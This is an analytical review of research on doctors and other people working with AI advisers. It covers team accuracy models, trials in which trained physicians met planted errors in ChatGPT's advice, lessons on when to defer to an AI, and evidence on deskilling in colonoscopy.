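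People find it hardest to stay attentive when the AI seems confident. The fact-checkers, for example, spent less time on statements that GPT-4o rated true with high confidence. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes drills in which an organisation deliberately worsens the AI's advice to see whether users notice. A hospital could do this with past cases, planting some confident wrong answers and deleting some correct alerts.

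The score should compare how often trainees catch planted errors with how often they reject sound advice. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, trainees may learn to override the tool too often. The hospital should then tell trainees the tool's real error rate and check their overrides again in ordinary work.

### Which lesson pays

The accuracy formula shows what some of these lessons would be worth. Consider a radiologist who is right 80% of the time alone and an AI that is right 85% of the time. The radiologist already has 30% of the AI's evidence, ignores this overlap, and has a trust weight of 0.285, like the ChatBench workers. Since accuracy alone is Φ(√(capability/2)), the capabilities are

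*h* = 2 × 0.8416² = 1.417 and *a* = 2 × 1.0364² = 2.148

Before training, the weights on the two sources are 1 and 0.285, so

*r* = (1.417 + 0.285 × 2.148) / √[2(1.417 + 0.285² × 2.148 + 2 × 0.285 × 0.3 × 2.148)] = 2.029 / 1.979 = 1.025

and the team is right Φ(1.025) = 84.7% of the time, slightly less often than the AI alone. Training that raises the trust weight to 1 makes both weights 1:

*r* = 3.565 / 3.116 = 1.144, which gives 87.4%

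If the radiologist also learns to allow for overlap, the ideal weights are 0.631 and 0.811:

*r* = 2.636 / 2.296 = 1.148, which gives 87.5%

The same steps with an overlap of 0.6 give the second row of this table.

| Overlap | Before training | Trust weight raised to 1 | Overlap taught as well | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 84.7% | 87.4% | 87.5% | 85% |
| 0.6 | 82.7% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85% |

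Kong and colleagues prove that the gap between a real user and an ideal one always splits into a loss from misplaced trust and a loss from correlation neglect. At an overlap of 0.3, misplaced trust accounts for 2.6 points and correlation neglect for 0.1. Teaching users about overlap helps so little because only the ratio of the two weights affects decisions, and a ratio of 1 is already close to the ideal 1.28. A trainer could teach the 1.28 ratio directly, without explaining overlap, and users would make the same decisions.

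At an overlap of 0.6, training can still raise the team's accuracy by 2.5 points. But the hospital could get nearly all of that gain by letting the AI decide alone, since even a team that uses the AI ideally is only 0.1 points more accurate. Raising the trust weight to 1 without teaching overlap leaves the team less accurate than the AI alone.

Improving the radiologist's own skill can help the team more than either lesson, provided they learn to use evidence the AI lacks. Take the radiologist with a trust weight of 1 and an overlap of 0.3, and suppose they study until they are right 83% of the time when working alone. If they have learned to use evidence the AI lacks, the team's accuracy rises from 87.4% to 89.0%. If they have learned to use evidence the AI already has, the team's accuracy barely changes, at about 87.3%, because the team gains no new evidence and the radiologist counts more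 of the old evidence twice.

### The argument for training

The case for spending money on these lessons rests on four premises:

1. Much of the team's loss comes from how people use the AI.
2. Training can change that behaviour.
3. What people learn carries over to real cases and to later versions of the AI.
4. Training is worth more than redesigning the system or automating the decision.

**The loss comes from behaviour.** Researchers usually measure this loss against an ideal user, so some of what looks like bad behaviour may be a lack of information, such as how often the AI's errors coincide with the person's own. Defenders of training can reply that a hospital can work out much of this information from its records and teach it. The hospital can also use a fairer standard, such as a rule based only on facts that people could be given. On ChatBench, such a rule did better than the workers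 who used GPT-4o but not those who used Llama. Because the premise can hold for one AI but not another, a hospital should test it on its own tool before paying for a course.

**People can learn to behave differently**, but the evidence is much stronger for teaching one clear correction at a time than for teaching people to weigh several sources at once. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment saw 50 examples and still combined the evidence badly. The fact-checkers saw the right answer after every statement and hardly improved. Li and Steyvers' participants learned quickly, perhaps because their feedback concerned a single question, whether to believe the AI. A clinician who learns only that a diagnosis was wrong can't tell whether they gave too much weight to the AI or to their own judgment. Even in the simple task, when Li and Steyvers reversed the signal so that high confidence meant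 the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to adapt, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

What users learn about an AI may not last, because an update can make it wrong. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who has learned to trust an AI's predictions about which elderly patients will return to hospital. The developer then replaces the AI with a version that is right 98% of the time instead of 95%, but the new version's errors fall on elderly patients, for whom the doctor still trusts its predictions.

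In an experiment with 150 rounds of the Marvin game, an update halfway through raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Teams improved if the update introduced no new kinds of error, but if it did, they scored lower than teams that kept the old version, because workers had to relearn when to trust Marvin.

New errors can be common after an update. Bansal and colleagues measure them with

compatibility = share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right

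In one test, researchers trained a model on data from 200 patients to predict deaths in hospital, then trained a new version on data from 5,000. The AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but compatibility was only 40%. Most updates change a model less than this 25-fold increase in data did, so their compatibility may be higher.

Developers can preserve what users know about an AI's errors by penalising the new version during training for errors on cases the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues found that this could make an update considerably more compatible with little loss of accuracy, although complete compatibility required a larger loss. A hospital can also repeat the lessons on error patterns after each update. Skill and well-judged confidence should last longer, because neither depends on a particular AI. General warnings may last too. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites an experiment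 in which a brief lesson on how a model's performance varies between kinds of data made people less likely to over-rely on it in unfamiliar cases. Games with dots or coloured shapes can't show whether any of this carries over from practice sessions to a busy clinic.

In the worked example, training helps slightly more than redesigning the AI. If the developer could remove the overlap and keep the AI's accuracy at 85%, the untrained radiologist's team would improve from 84.7% to 87.2%, a gain of 2.5 points. Raising the trust weight to 1 without the redesign adds 2.6 points. Redesign can also make training more valuable. With no overlap, the same change in trust weight adds 3.7 points, taking the team to 90.9%. Changing the display can help too. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

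Training looks less useful when the team is compared with the AI working alone. If the AI in the example were right 92% of the time, with the overlap still at 0.3, the untrained team would be right 87.6% of the time and an ideal user 92.1%. Perfect training would add 4.5 points but leave the team only 0.1 points ahead of the AI. Broken-leg cases and decisions for which someone must be accountable are good reasons to train people for the cases they still decide. But as a way to beat the AI across all cases, training has most to offer while the AI is about as accurate as the people using it.

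### Advice for novices and experts

Telling people to trust AI more, or to trust it less, changes how often they accept advice without helping them tell right advice from wrong, so a course that does this can replace one kind of error with the other. Advice to trust the AI more would have suited the ChatBench workers who used GPT-4o, but it would be bad for someone who ignores a large overlap with a weaker AI, or for the inexperienced mammogram readers who followed wrong suggestions about cancer. Those people would need the opposite advice. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* notes that some earlier interventions backfired or turned over-reliance into under-reliance.

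Better advice specifies the cases it applies to. In the hypothetical hospital where the AI is better on small clots and the radiologist is better on unusual anatomy, a useful rule would be to follow the AI on small clots unless the scan shows something the AI could not have taken into account.

The right rule also depends on who is using it. Suppose the AI is right 85% of the time, a novice working alone 70% of the time and an expert working alone 90% of the time. The novice and the expert each have 20% of the AI's evidence, which makes up 78% of what the novice knows but 13% of what the expert knows. The ideal novice therefore gives the AI's evidence 3.7 times the weight of their own and is right 85.2% of the time, barely more often than the AI. The ideal expert gives it 0.9 times the weight of their own and is right 93.7% of the time.

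Novices should therefore usually accept this AI's answer and ask a senior colleague when something looks wrong, because their overrides are unlikely to help. This makes them accurate now but won't make them experts, so they also need practice without the AI. Caplin and colleagues found that people with low ability who knew it was low gained the most from AI, although low-ability participants also tended to judge themselves less accurately. Honest feedback on how accurate they are without the AI may therefore be the most useful early lesson for novices.

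Experts have more to gain from learning exactly where the AI outperforms them. The knee radiologists lost far more by rejecting correct advice than by following wrong advice, so more warnings about automation bias would not have addressed their main problem. Before overriding the AI, an expert could name the evidence it lacked or the known weakness that applies to the case.

A hospital should decide who counts as a novice by testing people on its own cases. Years of experience did not predict which bail judges beat the algorithm, and a senior doctor may be a novice at a task they rarely perform.

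## Trials of instruction given before people use the AI

Physicians in Pakistan had to complete a course in using AI before joining any of three randomised trials by the computer scientist Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues. During the trials, the physicians could consult ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), while they diagnosed written cases. The course for the first two trials lasted 20 hours and included lessons on recognising wrong answers.

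### Three trials with trained physicians

The first trial, reported in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, ran from December 2024 to May 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 60 physicians to use either GPT-4o and conventional resources or conventional resources alone. Each physician had 75 minutes for up to six cases. Graders gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

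Among the 58 physicians who finished, those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (95% confidence interval, 23 to 32). Both groups took about the same amount of time. This is a very large augmentation, but GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so the teams fell well short of complementarity.

LUMS, Qazi's university in Lahore, also reports that physicians outscored the AI in 31% of cases. Qazi attributes this to warning signs and details of the patient's situation that the AI seems to have missed. If so, overriding the AI could help in these cases. But scores on a case vary between physicians, so some would have outscored the AI by luck even if they had nothing to add.

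The second trial, in the summer of 2025, tested what physicians trained in AI do when its advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians diagnosed six cases, each with a recommendation from GPT-4o that they could consult or ignore. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unchanged, while for the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

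Physicians scored 84.9% with the unchanged recommendations and 73.3% with the altered ones, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. They put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered physicians' scores by about 28 points on each case with an error. But some physicians may have noticed an error, stopped trusting ChatGPT and then done worse on cases where its advice was sound. These two situations would call for different lessons, because physicians trusted ChatGPT too much in the first and too little in the second.

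The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the altered advice was worse than no advice, and it can't establish complementarity. If every planted error put a wrong diagnosis first, the altered advice was right in at most half of the cases, and the physicians did much better than someone who copied it, but they might have done better still by themselves.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the drop may reflect wrong information in general, not deference to machines. A physician who read the same wrong diagnosis in a colleague's notes might have made the same mistake. The experiment that Sánchez cites supports this objection, because wrong advice did similar harm whether physicians thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Qazi and colleagues could have tested the objection by giving a third group the same errors under a human expert's name.

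The patient suffers the same harm either way, but the training needed to prevent it may differ. If physicians tend to accept any plausible wrong diagnosis, a lesson about the weaknesses of LLMs addresses only part of the problem. Practice in checking every suggested diagnosis against the findings in the case, whether it came from an LLM or a person, might help more.

For the third trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, recruited 72 trained physicians. All of them could consult recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and this time three recommendations contained planted errors in both groups. One group also saw two cues next to the advice:

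- ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, so that physicians would know roughly what to expect.
- An accuracy rating for the particular recommendation, with a traffic light. Both came from the average of three LLMs of different families.

According to the trial's registration, which Syfrah (2026) reproduces, the light was red if the three models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if that average was 100%, and orange in between. A green light still came with a standard warning.

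Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the cues probably helped, though the benefit could be small. Besides reminding physicians to be careful, the traffic light gave them additional evidence about whether each recommendation was right.

The planted errors may have made the warning light seem more effective than it would be in a clinic. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so there was little reason to expect other models to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, models trained on similar data may make it too, and the light could then stay green. Half of the recommendations were wrong, which also gave the light unusually many chances to help.

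### Why none of the three measures the effect of training

A randomised trial measures the effect of whatever differs between its groups. In these trials, training did not differ.

| Trial | Physicians | Who had training | What differed between the groups | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58 | Everyone | Access to GPT-4o | +27.5 points |
| Second | 44 | Everyone | Planted errors in three of six recommendations | −14.0 points |
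| Third | 72 | Everyone | Accuracy cues next to the advice | +7.6 points |

The report of the first trial concludes that the result shows a critical need for AI education, and LUMS describes training as essential because access to AI is not enough. Both conclusions go beyond the data, because untrained physicians with GPT-4o might have scored 50%, or they might have scored 71% like the trained ones. The second trial shows that physicians were still vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of instruction, but not whether they would have been more vulnerable without the course.

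Measuring the effect of training requires physicians who go without it, ideally in a design that also varies who has the AI.

People who believe that training works can point to an earlier American trial that did not include such a course, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had a median score of 76% with an LLM (the figure that the *JAMA* essay cites) and 74% without one. The adjusted difference of 2 points could be due to chance. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it.

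Compared with physicians who had no LLM, the Americans gained about 2 of the 16 points they would have gained by copying the LLM, while the trained physicians in Pakistan gained 27.5 of 39. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work as suggesting that LLMs may help more when clinicians also receive AI-literacy training.

But the two trials differed in many ways besides the course. The physicians in Pakistan used a later model and had 75 minutes instead of 60. They also started far lower, at 43% compared with 74%, so they may have followed the AI's advice more readily with or without a course.

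More recent work with medical students has the same gap in its design. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave second-year students a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Of the 185 students, 65 became more accurate and 26 became less accurate, with the weakest students gaining the most.

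Hayden and colleagues also asked students how much the AI had influenced them. Students whose answers improved and students whose answers got worse both rated its influence higher than students whose accuracy stayed the same. They knew that the AI had influenced them, but apparently not whether it had made their answers better or worse. The lecture had not given them that ability, though it's unclear whether it helped a little, because the study had no comparison group that missed the lecture.

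A trial planned in China comes closer to isolating the effect of instruction. According to Tundra Space's *Large Language Model Assistance for Clinical Decision-Making Among Rural Physicians*, Peking University Third Hospital plans to enrol 240 rural physicians and lists brief training in LLM use as one of the interventions. The training covers follow-up questions, checking the model's information, and high-risk situations in which physicians should not rely on it. Some physicians will use the LLM DeepSeek-V4 from the start, while others will answer on their own first and then use it as a second opinion. The trial can measure the effect of the training if it compares trained and untrained physicians who have the same access to DeepSeek-V4.

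### Teaching people where the AI fails

Hussein Mozannar, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and colleagues varied instruction in two studies with online workers. In the first, *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, 150 participants answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. For each question, they could write an answer or press a button to let a simulated AI answer for them. The AI was always right on some of 11 topics, such as soccer or music, and always wrong on the others.

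One group of 50 first worked through nine examples. After each one, they saw the right answer and the AI's answer. They then saw two related examples, one to leave to the AI and one to answer themselves, and wrote a rule about when to trust the AI. During the test they could reread their rules but could not see the AI's answers.

A second group of 50 had no lessons but could see the AI's answer to each question before deciding. A third group of 50 had lessons based on a different way of choosing and explaining examples. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer.

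| Group | Score |
|---|---|
| Taught with the new method | 58.2 |
| Taught with the other method | 52.9 |
| Untaught, but shown the AI's answers | 57.6 |
| AI alone | 46.7 |

The taught group did about as well as the untaught group despite having less information during the test. This suggests that the lessons helped, but the scores don't show how much, because the groups differed in both instruction and information. Taught people working with the AI scored 11.5 points higher than the AI alone. Whether they achieved complementarity is unknown, because the researchers did not measure how well people did without the AI.

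The lessons mainly helped people choose which questions to answer themselves. On those questions, taught participants scored 67.6 and untaught participants 57.6. On the questions they left to the AI, taught participants scored 50.7 and untaught participants 57.8.

The half of the taught group who wrote accurate rules scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the other half. The rules may not explain the difference, because the participants who wrote accurate ones may simply have been more careful workers. Even these participants scored only 53.4 on the questions they left to the AI. Consistently following accurate rules would have raised that score close to 100, at least for the nine topics they had studied, so they apparently found it easier to learn where the AI fails than to act on that knowledge.

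In the second study, Mozannar and colleagues tested their automatically generated rules. Participants looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads and could see an AI's prediction and confidence. Each condition had 50 people, who each judged 20 images. Everyone first saw a card showing the average accuracy of people and of the AI, and the AI's accuracy on several kinds of image. For example, the AI was right on 90% of images with more than five traffic lights but only 62% of those with one to four.

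The taught group then had one lesson for each rule. They judged an example, learned whether they and the AI were right, and read the rule for similar images. Afterwards, they repeated the lessons they got wrong. The researchers also ran the experiment with multiple-choice exam questions, for which GPT-3.5 gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation. In some conditions, the screen showed the relevant rule during the test as a recommendation to use or ignore the AI.

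| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Team without lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Team with lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Team with recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Team with lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On the traffic light images, the lessons raised the team's accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 points. Taught participants also took less time, about 6 seconds per image instead of 8. The taught team was more accurate than both people alone and the AI alone, which is the best evidence here that instruction can produce complementarity. That evidence is still weak, since the team's lead over the AI was 3.6 points, about 2.4 times its standard error, and its 4.1-point lead over people alone falls just short of statistical significance.

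Mozannar and colleagues credit the rules because a simpler course, with examples and feedback but no rules, did not significantly beat the untaught team. But that course reached 80.4%, and the 2.2-point gap between the two courses could easily be due to chance, so some of the benefit may have come from practice with feedback.

The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. GPT-3.5 was 20 points more accurate than people, so lessons on when to ignore it had less room to help. Its explanations also often expressed uncertainty, which gave even people who had no lessons a hint about when to doubt it. The first reason agrees with the models of complementarity. In the traffic-light task, where the lessons did help, people and the AI were only half a point apart in accuracy.

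Seeing recommendations during the test did not make up for having had no lessons. On the exam questions, people who saw recommendations but had no lessons scored about 5 points lower than people who saw no recommendations, though this difference could be due to chance. They also took 6 seconds longer per question.

A hospital could not easily copy either course for its doctors, because the simulated AI in the first study made far more regular errors than a real one, and the second course required records of how people decide with and without the AI. Crowd workers with a few minutes of practice may also have more to learn about a task than radiologists do, so the same lessons could help specialists less.

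Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, tested more general lessons. They randomly assigned members of the public to receive either no tutorial or one of several tutorials on machine learning. Some were interactive, and some covered the specific model that participants would use.

The tutorials helped only participants who were good at the task. These participants relied less on the model where they could outperform it, but only if their tutorial was interactive and about that model. Participants who were poor at the task relied on the model as much as before, whichever tutorial they had, which may have been the right response for novices. A change in reliance doesn't by itself show that a team beat the model alone.

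### Meeting failures during practice

A trainer can let people experience an automated system's failures instead of explaining where it fails. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in a 2008 experiment in which people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. The researchers exposed some trainees to rare wrong diagnoses. These trainees later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the other trainees did, although some risk of complacency remained.

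A companion experiment looked at missed alarms. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 participants. During training, some of them experienced faults for which the aid raised no alarm, while the others only heard that failures might occur. The researchers then looked for two kinds of mistake:

- An *omission error* means overlooking a problem because the aid raised no alarm.
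- A *commission error* means following the aid's advice when it is wrong.

People who had experienced missed alarms made fewer omission errors than those who had only received the warning. But they were no better at checking the aid's diagnoses and made just as many commission errors. With 24 participants, a modest effect on commission errors could easily have gone undetected. Still, the pattern suggests that people learn to watch for the kind of failure they have experienced.

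In radiology, a missed alarm corresponds to a cancer that the AI leaves unmarked, and a wrong diagnosis corresponds to a false alert. Training that uses only false alerts may therefore do little to help radiologists catch unmarked cancers, the cases in which the British breast-screening readers did much worse with AI prompts. The Berlin experiments measured checking and errors, so they don't show whether people and the aid together did better than the aid alone.

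One staged failure may also make people too cautious. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. They found that failures affected people more strongly than good experiences did. This helps explain why a few failures in training can make people more careful but might also lead them to reject sound advice.

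Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found automation bias in both novices and experts and concluded that it "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The second trial in Pakistan is consistent with the view that training doesn't eliminate the bias, since physicians fell for planted errors after 20 hours of instruction. But training can still help. The trainees who had experienced missed alarms made fewer omission errors, and the traffic-light lessons made people more accurate.

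### What European law asks

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that their overseers can remain aware of automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The original Act also required developers and users of AI at every risk level to give their staff sufficient AI literacy. When the European Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, it wanted to replace this duty with a requirement that governments and the Commission encourage AI literacy.

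The rules on overseers require competence and training but do not require the training to improve accuracy by any minimum amount. A hospital might well meet these rules with a course like the one in Pakistan.

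## Skills gained and lost while working with AI

Clinicians keep learning about an AI on the job long after any course ends, and working with it may change how well they read cases without it. Both affect complementarity, because a team's accuracy depends on the human's own skill and on how much the human's errors differ from the AI's.

In the earlier worked example, with an overlap of 0.3 and a trust weight of 1, a radiologist who is right 80% of the time alone reaches 87.4% with the AI. If the radiologist's accuracy alone fell to 76% after some years with the AI, the effect on the team would depend on which evidence the radiologist had lost. By the accuracy formula, losing evidence that the AI lacks would lower the team's accuracy to 85.5%, barely above the AI's 85%. Losing only evidence that the AI also has would raise the team's accuracy slightly, to 88.0%, because the radiologist used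 to count that evidence twice. In that case, a hospital that tracked only the team's accuracy would not notice the loss of skill until the AI broke down and the radiologist had to work alone.

### Novices learning from an AI

*Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments at a large teaching hospital in China. The participants were master's students in medicine with no training in reading scans. In the first experiment, 336 students heard a one-hour lecture and then attended a 25-minute workshop in which an instructor went through ten real cases. They then practised on 30 chest scans, judging whether the nodule (a small spot on the lung) in each was cancerous.

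The researchers randomly varied whether students saw the AI's output in the workshop, during practice, at both stages or at neither. The output included an outline of the nodule, measurements such as its size and density, and a probability of cancer. Students who never saw it were right on 68% of the practice scans. Accuracy was 71% for students who saw it only in the workshop, 75% for those who saw it only during practice and 81% for those who saw it at both stages. The AI alone was right on 25 of the 30 scans (83%), so even the best group achieved augmentation but not complementarity.

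The comparison between 75% and 81% accuracy is a randomised test of training, because both groups had the AI in practice and differed only in their workshop. Including the AI in the workshop raised the team's accuracy by 6 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 9). Students from that workshop rejected the AI's correct answers 16% of the time, compared with 23% for the others. Both groups rejected its wrong answers about equally often (65% and 67%). Training with the AI therefore made students more willing to accept good advice without making them noticeably more likely to accept bad advice. However, the AI erred on only five scans, too few to say much about other kinds of error.

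Some of the 6 points probably came from reading scans better, not from using the AI better. Among students who practised without the AI, those from the AI workshop also did 3 points better.

Students who had the AI only during practice had a sensitivity 9 points lower than students who never saw it, a difference that accuracy alone does not show. Over the 30 scans, that group had roughly one more missed cancer and three fewer false alarms per student, which is worse overall if a miss is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. Students who had the AI at both stages seem to have avoided this loss. Their sensitivity was about 5 points higher than that of students who never saw the AI, though this result was borderline.

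The second experiment tested how well 240 new participants, all students, could read the last 15 of the 30 scans without the AI. Those who had never seen the AI were right on 78%, and those who had used it on the first 15 scans were right on 88%. A third group, who had seen only the AI's outlines and probabilities, in the workshop, scored 82%. He and colleagues conclude that novices can learn from scans an AI has labelled, even without an explanation of the labels.

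The participants were beginners and the AI was about as accurate as an experienced radiologist, so they had a lot to learn from it. The unaided scans came straight after the aided ones, so the results don't show whether the gain would last for months.

### Second opinions and shared errors

Doctors at this hospital often ask a colleague for a second opinion on a suspicious scan, and ask a third doctor if the two disagree. This helps only if colleagues make different mistakes, and people who learn from the same AI might come to make the same ones.

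He and colleagues checked by simulation. They repeatedly drew three students from the same group and took the majority answer as a committee's decision. They compared the committees' accuracy with what it would have been if the members' errors were independent. If the three members' error rates are *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃, that benchmark is

1 − (*q*₁*q*₂ + *q*₁*q*₃ + *q*₂*q*₃ − 2*q*₁*q*₂*q*₃)

| Students' use of the AI | One student | Committee of three | Committee with independent errors |
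|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: none | 68% | 70% | 76% |
| First experiment: workshop only | 71% | 73% | 80% |
| First experiment: practice only | 75% | 83% | 85% |
| First experiment: both | 81% | 89% | 91% |
| Second experiment, unaided scans: none | 78% | 82% | 87% |
| Second experiment, unaided scans: workshop only | 82% | 86% | 92% |
| Second experiment, unaided scans: first 15 scans | 88% | 93% | 96% |

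In the first experiment, adding two more opinions raised accuracy by only 2 points without the AI, but by 8 points when students had the AI in practice. Three-student committees that had the AI at both stages and decided by vote were right 89% of the time, more often than the AI alone, although the average student did not beat the AI.

When AI was used only in the workshop, committees stayed as far from the benchmark as before or moved slightly further away. He and colleagues suggest that people who use an AI in practice develop their own decision rules. Another possible explanation is that the AI helps with scans that fool nearly everyone. The benchmark treats all scans as equally hard, so committees fall short of it when some scans are like this, even if the members reason separately. Help with those scans would narrow the gap without making anyone's thinking more diverse.

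The committees also compare students with one another. Complementarity depends on whether a student's errors differ from the AI's. Students who learn to see scans as the AI does could come to make the same errors as the AI while still disagreeing among themselves.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Experienced doctors have more skill to lose. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one.

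*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI for spotting growths in the colon in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had the AI. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after the introduction (summarised in American College of Gastroenterology, 2025). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

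Before the AI was introduced, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 colonoscopies performed without the AI (22.4%). The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 10.5.

Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* also gives an adenoma detection rate of 25.3% for colonoscopies with the AI in the later period. Even with help, the doctors found adenomas less often than they previously had without it. They may have lost skill, or at least the habit of searching hard, with the AI making up for only about half of the loss. Or something else, such as a change in the patients, may have lowered the rate both with and without the AI.

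Workload is one possible explanation. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterward, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired.

Budzyń and Romańczyk said in an interview published in The Hospitalist that the fall was larger at centres with higher starting rates. Lost skill could produce that pattern, but so could chance, because a centre with an unusually good first three months would probably have had a lower rate afterwards anyway.

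If the loss of skill is real, trials of AI in colonoscopy may overstate how much AI improves doctors' performance. Doctors in a trial's control group may use AI on other days, so the trial would compare doctors using AI with doctors whose unaided skills had already declined from using it.

Two other studies found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

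| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, though, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one is possible. The AI had not helped these doctors, and they may never have come to rely on it. The inexperienced doctors gained more than a year of practice between the first phase and the last, and that practice could hide a loss.

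Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors worked without the AI on some days but still used it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The drop in Poland might therefore fade once doctors stop using the AI completely.

A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) tracked three years of colonoscopies at a centre that had the AI in half of its examination rooms. In 4,712 matched patients, detection without the AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates even improved in the rooms without it. However, three years of practice could again have masked some loss of skill.

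Sánchez, who searched the literature up to August 2026, found direct evidence of lost skill among physicians only in the Polish study, and reasonably treats it as a reason for further research, not as proof. An overview in Scientific American calls the early results on lost skills "not good", but only one of three colonoscopy studies found a loss.

### Explanations that raise confidence either way

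Even if people keep their skills, an AI can weaken their sense of when they are wrong. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical rotations. Each student answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and was randomly assigned to receive correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. The misleading explanations were plausible and often started from accurate premises. The results below come from Solan (2026), in *AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students*.

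| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence (out of 3) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Share of wrong answers that matched the misleading explanation's choice | 25% | 30% | 70% |

Students given misleading explanations chose the promoted option about 64% of the time, compared with about 20% for students given no explanation. Correct explanations raised accuracy by only 2 points, which could be due to chance. Both kinds raised confidence by the same amount. With misleading explanations, students were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so they could no longer use their confidence to tell which answers might be wrong.

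Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations harm such students more than correct ones help them. The overall harm would still depend on how often the AI is wrong. If students responded to a mixture of explanations as they did to each kind separately, the AI would lower their accuracy once more than about 14% of its explanations were misleading. That figure is very rough because the 2-point gain is uncertain.

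The students are also an extreme case. If each question had five options, guessing would have scored 20%, so these students had almost no knowledge to judge an explanation with. Because they answered with the explanations in front of them, the trial shows harm from wrong advice but not a loss of skill.

Medical students fared better in another randomised trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, where those working with an LLM achieved complementarity.

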